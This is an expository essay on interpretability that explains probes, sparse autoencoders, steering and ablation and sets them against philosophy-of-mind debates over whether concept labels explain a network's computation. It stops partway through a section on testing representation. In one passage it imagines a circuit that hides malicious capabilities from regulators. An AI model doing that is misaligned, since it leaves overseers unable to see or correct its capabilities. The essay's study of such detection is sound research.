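# What a concept label on a neural network's activations tells us about its computation

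## How activations get concept labels

A concept label is a human word or phrase, such as "deception" or "Paris", that a researcher attaches to a pattern of activity inside a neural network. Labelling is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns from it, and the resulting patterns have no names until researchers add them. Researchers hope the labels will help them predict a system's behaviour or catch signs of danger that its outputs do not show.

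Researchers disagree about whether concept labels explain anything about a network, which computes only with numbers. A good label may describe what some of those numbers do. Or it may only reflect a correlation between the numbers and text, in which case researchers would do better to describe the network's causal and functional structure without using human vocabulary. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what researchers are labeling and what they mean by the label.

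### Activations, neurons and directions

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. Researchers call the list that a layer produces for a given input its activation. Each position in the list is a neuron. A language model produces a separate list for every word or word-piece of a text. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of positions, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

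Say that a sentence about a con artist gives the activation (2, 1, 0). The first neuron then has the value 2, the second 1 and the third 0. A researcher can also look at combinations of neurons. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of possible activations, for example (0.8, 0.6, 0), and how far an activation points along it is a single number. To get it, one multiplies position by position and adds up:

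2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 2.2

Another sentence might give (0, 0, 5), which has a reading of 0 along the same direction even though it contains a bigger number. A neuron is the special case in which the direction has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. "Unit" is the general word for whatever part of the activations gets the label.

Neurons are the obvious things to label if each one responds to a single concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this convenient case, an image classifier in which each neuron is active only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. In real networks, a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) discusses a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the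 fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron isn't detecting something subtle that cats and cars have in common, since images optimised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each in its own right.

Neurons with several meanings also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. Language models also have such neurons. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues that counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

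### Linear representation and superposition

If single neurons are the wrong place to look, directions are the usual second guess. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, split the hypothesis into two parts: when several concepts are present their directions add up, and the intensity of a concept shows in how far the activation extends along its direction. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum,

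h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the direction of one concept and each α is the strength of that concept on the input at hand. These directions need not line up with neurons. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and no operation on that total treats single positions specially.

The weak version of the hypothesis applies to some concepts, and the strong version to all of them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It cites evidence against the strong version, including concepts that seem to lie along curved surfaces in activation space.

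According to the superposition hypothesis, a network also represents many more concepts than its activations have positions. A list of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap and interfere. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts using directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two unwanted readings are negative, so a later step that sets negative numbers to zero, as many networks have, removes them. When the first two concepts occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most concepts, such as Paris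 and beekeeping.

This small case also shows how superposition might produce polysemantic neurons. The first neuron takes a non-zero value for all three concepts, although we can't distinguish the second from the third by its value alone. Finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to establish superposition, however, which remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons were polysemantic even though there were enough of them for each concept to have its own.

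### From a unit to a word

There are several procedures for joining units and words, and they differ in which of the two comes first.

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as "deception". She collects texts, marks each one as deceptive or honest, runs them through the network and records the activations at some layer. She then trains a small classifier to predict the marks from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a direction and b is a constant, and outputs "deceptive" when the result is above zero. Training adjusts w and b until the outputs match the marks as well as possible, and the researcher gives the direction w the concept's label. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a probe finds only concepts that someone was already looking for and could define well enough to mark up the data.

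A concept's direction can be found without a classifier by collecting activations for two sets of inputs that differ in the concept, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. If the activations average (3, 2, 1) for deceptive texts and (1, 0.5, 1) for honest ones, the difference is (2, 1.5, 0). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the same direction as before. The inputs can be very short. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) contrasted the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the assistant was doing something dangerous.

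A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the order round, and the units come before the words. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder converts an activation h into a longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each position in z, and it rebuilds the activation by adding those directions together, each multiplied by its number in z. In the standard version, training minimises

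‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises the total size of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for that sparsity. The learned directions are the SAE's features.

Features start out unlabelled, and researchers add labels later by inspection, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. A researcher runs a large body of text through the network, records where a given feature is most active, and asks a language model to summarise what those passages share. If they come from spy novels, phishing emails and poker manuals, the summary may well be "deception". A label produced this way is a top-context label. Sharkey and colleagues separate descriptions of what makes a unit active from descriptions of what happens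 once it is active. A top-context label rests entirely on evidence about what makes the unit active.

Which features an SAE finds also depends on the researcher's choices, such as its size. A small SAE may have one feature for cats where a larger one has separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Researchers call this feature splitting and often treat it as a defect, because they assume that only one decomposition can be the true one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that a decomposition of a network should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, much as biologists study organisms, cells and molecules without declaring one level the real one. If they are right, "cat" and "Siamese cat" can both be good labels for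 overlapping activity, and there may be no single answer to which of them the network "really" uses.

The most direct procedure is to train a language model to put activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the network under study to answer plain-English questions about activations. The prompt contains the number of a layer, a placeholder (in practice a question mark) for each activation, and a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder they add the activation v to the copy's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

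h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The copy learns from about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about instructions the network had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the place where the activation arose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead have one model describe an activation and another rebuild it from the description. Both methods can describe a whole activation in words, whereas a probe or an SAE identifies directions within it.

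### Changing the activity

So far the researcher has only watched the network. Three further procedures interfere with it.

Ablation removes a unit's activity and lets the rest of the computation continue. To ablate the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) from the activation (2, 1, 0), one subtracts 2.2 times the direction. This leaves (0.24, −0.32, 0), whose dot product with the direction is zero.

Steering adds to a unit's activity while the network runs. For example, adding three times the same direction, (0.8, 0.6, 0), to (2, 1, 0) gives (4.4, 2.8, 0). This raises the reading from 2.2 to 5.2 and may change what the network writes.

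Patching replaces a unit's value with the value it had on another input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is", putting them into the run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can mean a property of the input or something inside the network, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples. Olah and colleagues write that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which are inside the network, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for a property of the input, such as the colour red, but occasionally for a neuron or a direction.

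Philosophers of mind distinguish between a representation's vehicle, the thing inside a system that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the candidate vehicles are neurons and directions, and the candidate contents are things like dog heads, Paris or deception. An SAE feature is then at most a vehicle, and its label is a proposal about content. Which layer or direction in an image model does the representing is a separate question from whether the model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, so a researcher can find the right direction and still be wrong about what it represents.

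Williams and colleagues add that contents come in different kinds, which a one-word label tends to hide. "Paris" may stand for a city, or for the whole proposition that Paris is the capital of France. A system may also take different attitudes to the same proposition. Believing that the house is on fire, for example, differs from intending to set it on fire. Philosophers also have rival theories of content, which try to explain what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than cat-shaped things.

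Barez and colleagues define "feature" differently, as a structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and causally affects it. By that definition, calling a direction a feature requires some evidence of a causal effect, which neither a probe nor a list of top contexts provides. Using "feature" to mean the unit that an SAE finds is simpler and leaves open what the unit represents or does.

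### Four claims in one label

Suppose that an SAE feature carries the label "deception". Someone who attaches that word may be making any of four claims.

The input claim is that the feature is active if and only if the input contains deception. Checking this requires a definition of deception, but no knowledge of the rest of the network. Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical view of deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. This excludes jokes, fiction and honest mistakes, so the input claim would be false for a feature that was active on every false sentence.

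The use claim is that the network's later computation depends on the feature. The claim is not about deception, so it would still be true if ablating the feature changed only the spelling of the output.

The role claim is that the feature does in the computation what its label suggests. A feature labelled "deception" could, for example, help the network recognise that a character in a story is lying, or help it produce misleading answers of its own. Sharkey and colleagues warn that these roles may be hard to tell apart, and the difference matters greatly to anyone worried about a dishonest AI system. Even within the second role, a single label could cover very different behaviours. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits, or sets of connected units, that withhold information: one hides malicious capabilities from regulators, another suppresses the home addresses of public figures,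 and a third holds back a diagnosis and sends a user with chest pain to emergency care.

The content claim is that the feature's state is about deception, and so can be wrong about it. Suppose the feature activates on an honest letter from a bank. If the content claim is true, the network has made an error, because its state represents an honest letter as deceptive. If the claim is false, the network has not made that error, but the researcher may have chosen the wrong label, and "messages about money" might have been more accurate.

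These claims are logically separate, except that the role claim seems to imply the use claim. If a feature does a job in the computation, then the computation depends on it, though the reverse does not hold. An activation can carry information that no later layer uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing, so the input claim may hold while the use claim fails. A feature might push the network towards misleading answers on prompts that contain no deception, which would satisfy the role claim but not the input claim. The bank letter also violates the input claim, which allows no exceptions, but the content claim allows for such cases. The following sections cover which of the four claims each kind of evidence can support, from philosophical argument to audits of deployed models.

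## The argument that computation depends only on form

Before looking at any experiment, one can ask whether a concept label could explain a network's computation at all. A familiar line of argument from the philosophy of mind implies that it couldn't. Applied to neural networks, it goes like this:

1. Every step of a network's computation is arithmetic on numbers.
2. Renaming every unit changes none of those numbers, and so changes no output.
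3. Whatever makes no difference to a process does not explain it.
4. Therefore, concept labels explain nothing about the network's computation.

The activation (2, 1, 0) and the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) from the earlier example give a reading of 2.2. If the next layer multiplies this reading by 3 and subtracts 5, it passes on 1.6, whether the researcher calls the direction "deception", calls it "beekeeping" or leaves it unnamed. The first two premises are hard to deny. Most of the dispute is over the third, and whether renaming a unit is a good way to find out what makes a difference to the computation.

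### From UNDERSTAND to the syntactic theory of mind

The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the renaming test in 1976, on programs that people wrote by hand. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his complaint that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed, because of the names, that the parts did those things. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He suggested that the researcher call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) repeats another of McDermott's examples, a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two tokens, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second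 token G1073 leaves the program running as before but makes it look much less impressive.

McDermott left open the possibility that such names are sometimes accurate. G0034 might implement part of understanding, but the evidence would have to come from what the loop does. Interpretability researchers work in the opposite order, since an SAE feature begins as something like G0034 and gets its English name later, but they need the same kind of evidence. Mitchell warns that suggestive terms can shape how experts think about their systems, even when those experts regard the terms as shorthand.

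In a 1980 paper, which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that mental processes are computations and that computations are formal. They apply to representations because of something like their shapes, and never because of their truth, reference or meaning. Fodor called this the formality condition, and admitted that he could define "formal" only as whatever isn't semantic.

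One of Fodor's examples is a machine that answers baseball questions. Asked who had the most wins by a National League pitcher since Dizzy Dean, it types out that Robin Roberts won 28. The programmer may read this as a statement about Roberts, but the machine has no access to that reading, and its computations would be the same without it. Fodor's other example is Terry Winograd's program from the early 1970s, which seemed to move blocks around and could discuss what it had done with them. There were no blocks, but Winograd had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if there were. The program ran perfectly well even though all its "beliefs" were false.

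In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which characters to hand back in response to which others. The rules identify the characters only by shape. With good enough rules, his answers match those of a native speaker, although he understands none of the questions. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer has "a syntax but no semantics". Any meaning its symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program it and read its output. Course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library present a slightly stronger version of his view, in which a program's symbols can stand for anything the programmer or user wants.

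Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese. This dispute is about understanding, so one could accept Searle's conclusion and still think that the label "restaurant" on a component helps explain how the room answers questions about restaurants. His argument therefore bears on the content claim much more than on the role claim.

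In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich proposed a syntactic theory of mind, on which cognitive scientists should describe mental states by their syntax and explain behaviour by how these states interact, leaving content out. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) restates one of his reasons, the Autonomy argument. He assumes that psychological explanations should use only properties that depend on an organism's current internal physical state. If Stich had an exact physical duplicate in a far corner of the universe, where another statesman was called Eisenhower, Stich's belief that Eisenhower played golf would be about one man and his duplicate's belief would be about the other, though nothing inside the two believers would differ. Stich concludes that psychologists shouldn't use what a belief is about to explain behaviour.

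This argument is better than the one from renaming. Renaming a unit changes only the researcher's label for it. Hearts would still beat if we stopped calling them pumps, but the fact that a heart is a pump explains a good deal. In Stich's example, the name "Eisenhower" stays the same and what the belief is about changes, but the internal process does not. A sceptic about concept labels should therefore replace the second premise with the stronger claim that no output changes if we change what a unit is about while holding all the numbers fixed.

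### Concepts in neural networks

Fodor and Stich were thinking of computers that manipulate sentence-like symbols. Stich says that his syntactic account does not fit comfortably with connectionism, the 1980s research programme from which today's neural networks descend. A neural network has only weights and activations, with no stored sentences whose grammar could guide the process. Two arguments from that period suggest that concepts describe a neural network even less well than they describe a conventional program.

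Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that descriptions of a neural network in terms of concepts are only approximate. The exact laws apply to the activity of individual neurons, while a concept corresponds to a pattern across many of them. He compared the two levels of description to Newtonian and quantum mechanics, with the concepts on the Newtonian side. In one of his examples, the pattern for an empty cup is subtracted from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it. The remainder represents coffee in a cup, a hot brown liquid that touches porcelain, rather than coffee in general. Ground coffee in a can would leave a different remainder.

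Researchers still find directions by a subtraction of this kind, and Smolensky's worry applies to them too. A "deception" direction computed from phishing emails may differ from one computed from spy novels. But an approximate description can still explain things, as Newton's laws explain how bridges carry loads. If Smolensky is right, we should expect concept labels to have exceptions, but it doesn't follow that they explain nothing.

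In 1990, William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon went further and argued that when we explain an action by a belief, we assume that the belief is a separate state, which may help cause what we do on one occasion and play no part on another. For example, Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes that she can do either at the office. If she goes there, it makes sense to ask which reason she acted on, and she may have gone only to send the email.

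They then described a small network with 16 input neurons, four hidden neurons and one output, which they had trained to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. The same weights stored the information about all 16 sentences, with no separate part for "Dogs have fur", so it seemed to make no sense to ask whether the network used that item when it judged another sentence. They trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, and its weights differed throughout. The two networks shared nothing obvious that could be identified as the belief that dogs have fur.

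They concluded only that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the kind that common sense assumes. Bogdan (2015) rejects this assumption about common sense, arguing that everyday psychology is a social practice of using and sharing information about one another, and doesn't commit us to any particular architecture of the mind. If so, people can go on talking about beliefs however the brain stores them. Interpretability researchers can't use this defense so easily, because someone who labels a direction "Paris" and says that it helps to produce French answers is making a claim that requires one part of the network to have a causal role of its own.

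Larger networks may have such parts even if one with four hidden neurons does not. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they do, in reply to a related argument by the philosopher Martin Davies (1990). Davies asked when a network has tacit knowledge of a rule, which is more than behaving as the rule describes and less than having the rule written down inside it. Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have memorised every sentence separately, or it might have one component that handles all sentences about the Eiffel Tower, however they are worded, and another for the Brandenburg Gate. Davies calls such a component a causal common factor and holds that tacit knowledge requires one.

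He thought neural networks would fail this requirement, for Smolensky's reason. If the pattern for "coffee" changes with its context, the inputs share no constant property that a common component could respond to. Budding answers that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models give similar words similar activations, and this similarity may be enough to send two inputs through the same component.

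As evidence, Budding cites Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, changing one should not have changed its paraphrases. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or changed unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that editing other places in a model could work about as well, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact.

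Budding is replying to Davies, but the same evidence would count against extending Ramsey, Stich and Garon's conclusion to large language models. The evidence is not enough to justify a concept label, though. Budding, like Davies, allows that a causal common factor may have no description in human terms. A network could have a separable component that handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and "Eiffel Tower" could still be a poor description of what the component does, for instance if it also handled radio masts.

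### Can content explain without making a difference?

If the sceptic is right that changing what a unit represents, without changing any numbers, leaves the output the same, does it follow that content explains nothing?

Fodor proposed the formality condition, which says that computation depends only on form, but he still thought content was a good way to sort thoughts. Suppose John wants to meet the girl who lives next door. If he thinks of her that way, we can predict that he will call on his neighbour. If he believes that the girl he wants to meet is in Latvia, we can't, even if she is in fact the girl next door. John's behaviour depends on how he represents her, which we describe by giving the content of his thought. Fodor proposed that thoughts can differ in content only if they also differ in form. The difference in form is what affects behaviour, but sorting thoughts by content still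 works because the differences in content that matter to behaviour come with differences in form. He allowed for exceptions. When two people each think "I'm ill", for example, the form may be the same although one thought is true and the other false.

The corresponding view of a neural network is that "Paris" and "Rome" can be informative labels for two directions, because the directions differ and later layers treat them differently. In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, Fodor compared psychological laws to the rule that tall parents tend to have tall children. The rule is true and worth knowing, even though the mechanism is genetic and the property of being tall is not part of the account of how it works.

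Generalisations like this could be useful for comparing networks. Suppose researchers train two language models from different random starting weights, and both learn to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We would learn nothing about one model from a complete list of the other's multiplications. But if each model has a direction that is active for Paris and makes French answers more likely, the label "Paris" describes something they have in common. Stich had claimed that syntactic theories capture a wider range of generalisations than theories that use content. The philosopher Frances Egan (1989) objected on similar grounds, arguing that content-based theories readily explain a large class of regularities in behaviour that syntactic theories apparently cannot.

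Ramsey, Stich and Garon could answer that two networks may store the same information and have nothing else in common, in which case a shared label would hide that they work differently. This is possible, but we would have to compare actual networks to find out whether it happens.

If the sceptical argument worked, it would also apply to brains and ordinary programs. The flow of ions through the wall of a nerve cell doesn't depend on what anyone calls the cell, or on what its activity is about. So if we can't use a unit for Paris to explain a network's answer, we can't use someone's belief that the Louvre is in Paris to explain why she bought a train ticket. Similarly, a payroll program runs the same if a programmer renames its variable "tax" to G0034. But "it overpaid everyone because it never subtracted the tax" may still be the correct explanation of a bug, and a far better one than a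 printout of the machine's instructions.

Searle would object to the comparison with brains, because he thinks brains have causal powers that produce meaning and programs lack them. Even if he's right, the ions still move according to the laws of chemistry, and he hasn't explained what further difference meaning makes to them. Stich could accept the comparison and its consequence. His official thesis was that scientific psychology should not use the everyday notions of belief and desire. That thesis allows that beliefs exist and that talking about them is useful in everyday life. But anyone who wants to keep beliefs in scientific explanations has a reason to reject the third premise.

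Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, takes the less sweeping view that content explains some psychological processes and not others. Some talk of content is like saying that water seeks its own level, which no one takes as an explanation. Many early perceptual processes draw on only a narrow range of information, and a purely computational description is enough for them. Other processes are open to revision by information from anywhere in the mind, and psychologists need content to say which of the states in these processes count as the same. Knoll adds that a single state's content might explain its part in one process but not in another. If this holds for neural networks too, the same label on the same unit could help explain what one layer does but not what another does.

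Fred Dretske agreed with the sceptic that meaning plays no part in how a mechanism runs at a given moment. A soprano's words have meaning, but they shatter a glass because of their pitch and volume, and would do so even if they were nonsense. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguished between what triggers a process and what explains its structure. In a thermostat, a drop in temperature triggers the process by bending a metal strip, which closes a switch that starts the furnace. The strip controls the furnace rather than the doorbell because an electrician connected it that way, and the electrician did so because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. Dretske argued that learning can also make such connections. An internal state comes to control a movement because of what the state indicates, and what it indicates then helps to explain the behaviour.

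Training a neural network may be similar. If a direction is active mainly on deceptive texts, and a stronger connection from it to later layers would reduce the error, training will tend to strengthen that connection. The direction's link with deception then helps explain why the network has these weights, even if arithmetic alone explains what the weights do with the next input. This explanation depends on the network's history, so it would not apply to an identical copy that arose by chance, even though the copy would produce the same outputs.

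Dretske's account also leaves the choice of label partly open. If the deceptive messages in the training data were nearly always about money, training would have strengthened the connection in the same way whether we call the direction "deception" or "messages about money". Choosing between the two labels requires a theory of what determines a state's content, such as a teleological theory, which appeals to what the state is supposed to do.

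### Steps that depend on particular contents

How much a label can explain may depend on the kind of step it describes. Nicholas Shea (2023) distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation, and Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, applies the distinction to current networks. How a content-specific step treats an input depends on the input's particular content, while a non-content-specific step applies the same procedure whatever the content.

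Suppose a network has learned to activate a unit for rain when a unit for dark clouds is active. This step leads to good predictions because dark clouds often bring rain. If we relabel the units "Tuesday" and "beekeeping", the arithmetic is unchanged, but we can no longer see why the step works. In one of Shea's examples, by contrast, a network learns from reward and stores memories of past situations. When it meets a new situation, it uses the same calculation to work out how similar each memory is to it. Exchanging one memory's content for another's wouldn't affect our explanation of why this procedure works.

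Philosophers have generally assumed that neural networks perform only content-specific steps. Millière agrees with Shea that modern networks also perform steps that are not content-specific. One of his examples is the induction head, a component of a language model that can look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The label "copies what came next last time" fits an induction head much better than the name of any object or topic. Millière adds that the distinction between the two kinds of step is a matter of degree in these networks but sharp in older symbolic programs.

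In the clouds example, the sceptic about labels is trying to explain how the network gets from one number to the next, and the label "rain" adds nothing to the arithmetic. The defender is trying to explain why the network is good at predicting the weather, which also requires knowing how the numbers relate to clouds and rain.

### A gate that computes either AND or OR

So far, the sceptic has assumed that the form of a computation is settled before anyone interprets it. The philosopher Oron Shagrir questions this with an electrical gate whose two inputs and one output each carry between 0 and 10 volts. A voltage counts as low if it is under 2.5, middle if it is between 2.5 and 5, and high if it is above 5. The output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle in every other case.

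To treat the gate as a logic gate, one has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. Here are two ways. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so six cases are enough.

| Inputs | Output | Low or middle = 0, high = 1 | Low = 0, middle or high = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
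| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND under the first grouping, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR under the second, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. For example, inputs of 1 volt and 7 volts give a middle output. These same voltages count as "0 and 1 gives 0" under the first grouping and as "0 and 1 gives 1" under the second.

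Shagrir concludes that the physical facts about the gate don't determine which of these computations it performs, so we have to look at the task. A safe that should open only when two people turn their keys needs AND, and an alarm that should sound when either of two detectors finds smoke needs OR. If content helps determine which computation is taking place, we can't describe the computation first and then ask whether content adds anything.

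Stich's own account of syntax leaves him open to this objection. He says that a brain state has its syntactic properties because of how it interacts with other states, so one couldn't detect them by examining the state in isolation. On his account, we may attribute syntax to a set of states only if their interactions match formal relations among abstract objects. But as the gate shows, the same interactions can match more than one set of formal relations. *Syntax, content and functionalism* (Aydede, 1996) argues that Stich's theory has the same faults that Stich finds in theories based on content, including vagueness and dependence on the observer.

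The obvious reply to Shagrir is that both groupings discard information. Let low, middle and high be 0, 1 and 2. The output is then the median of the two inputs and 1. With a low and a high input, for instance, it is the median of 0, 2 and 1, which is 1, or middle. This description covers all six cases, and the question of AND or OR comes up only when someone merges two of the three levels. The reply is especially strong for artificial neural networks, because engineers know the complete arithmetic and don't have to infer it from voltages.

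Hardly anyone explains a network by listing all its arithmetic. A researcher who says that a feature is "on" has grouped a range of values and ignored the differences among them, and she could have drawn the line elsewhere. She also has to choose directions, since a change of basis describes the same activation with different numbers. She may have good reasons for her grouping that don't involve content. For example, if everything connected to the gate's output reacts in the same way to low and middle voltages, that causal fact favours reading the gate as AND. But a readable description of a network's "form" still requires choices, and the sceptic has to defend them just as others have to defend their labels.

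### Mathematics with an everyday gloss

Egan developed the middle position most fully, in her work after the 1989 reply to Stich. She divides a computational account into a theory proper and a gloss. The theory proper specifies the mathematical function a system computes, along with the algorithm and internal structures that compute it. The gloss describes those structures in everyday terms, such as edges or hands, and connects the theory to what we wanted to explain.

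One of her examples is a theory of how the brain controls reaching. In a simplified two-dimensional version, if the hand is at (2, 1) and the target is at (5, 3), the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's and gets (3, 2), the movement it needs to make. In the theory proper, the system subtracts vectors, and the words "hand" and "target" belong to the gloss. The same mechanism would still subtract vectors in a system where the numbers related to sounds or prices, but the gloss would change. The gloss we choose depends partly on what we are interested in.

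On this view, the theory proper of our example direction would include the calculation that gives 2.2 and what later layers do with the result, while "deception" would be a gloss. The sceptic would then be mostly right, but labels would still be useful, because someone worried about dishonest AI systems has to connect 2.2 with dishonesty, and the mathematics doesn't do that.

The gate is a problem for Egan too, because whether it computes AND, OR or a median depends on how we assign numbers to voltages. She accepts that a computational theory interprets physical states as numbers, so a critic can ask why this interpretation belongs to the theory when the everyday one is only a gloss. For the individual numbers in an artificial network, the answer is that engineers designed the hardware to do arithmetic. That answer doesn't extend to the larger units that researchers pick out after training.

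Critics can also object that mathematics alone does not explain success. Subtraction explains why the result is (3, 2), but not why the hand reaches the cup. To explain that, we need to know that one pair of numbers corresponded to the hand's position and the other to the cup's. Egan can reply that a computational theory may include facts about the system's normal surroundings, such as the fact that these numbers vary with the position of the hand. That fact doesn't imply that the numbers are about the hand, or that they could be wrong about it. The disagreement is then over whether reliable correlation is enough to explain success and failure, or whether explaining failure also requires the idea that the system got something wrong.

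If a gloss depends on our purposes, it's also unclear how one could be false, yet at least a label's predictions about when a feature will be active are true or false regardless of anyone's purposes. Two researchers might label the same feature "deception" and "messages about money" to suit their own purposes. Under the first label, we would expect the feature to be inactive on an honest letter from a bank, and under the second, we would expect it to be active. Someone who wants to use the feature as a lie detector needs to know which prediction is right.

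That prediction belongs to the input claim, which the argument from form does not affect, since a label can fit the inputs without explaining anything. The argument does not affect the use claim either, which sceptics can test by ablation. It affects only part of the role claim, because that claim also implies that the unit affects later layers in certain ways. A sceptic would want to describe these effects without human vocabulary, and the dispute would then be about whether a word like "deception" summarises them well.

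The argument is a problem only for the content claim. If two networks have identical weights and receive identical inputs, every measurement of their activity will agree, even if a unit is about deception in one and about money in the other. So measurements of a network's present activity can't establish the content claim on their own. If the claim is true, something else must help make it true, such as the network's training history or its relations to the outside world.

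## What would make a label true

Anyone who makes a content claim needs a theory of what gives a state its content. Philosophers have proposed several, and they lead to different verdicts about the same unit. Suppose that a unit in a language model is active on most texts about Paris. It might stand for the city, for the word "Paris", for the capital of France (whichever city that happens to be) or for the prediction that the next word will be "Paris". These possibilities often go together in ordinary text, but a few odd texts pull them apart:

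| Text | The city | The word "Paris" | The capital of France | "Paris" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a night in the City of Light" | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| a story about a rancher in Paris, Texas | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| a novel about Lyon, the new capital of France | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| "Helen of Troy ran off with" | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

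(Helen ran off with a Trojan prince called Paris.) Each column shows when the unit would be active if it stood for the thing named at the top and never made a mistake. But a content claim allows for mistakes, so a unit that matched none of the columns could still stand for one of the four things.

### Three conditions and their tests

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests on activations. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform a task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete theory.

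The test for information uses a probe. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half of the texts are about Paris, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new texts is then evidence that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a text is about Paris.

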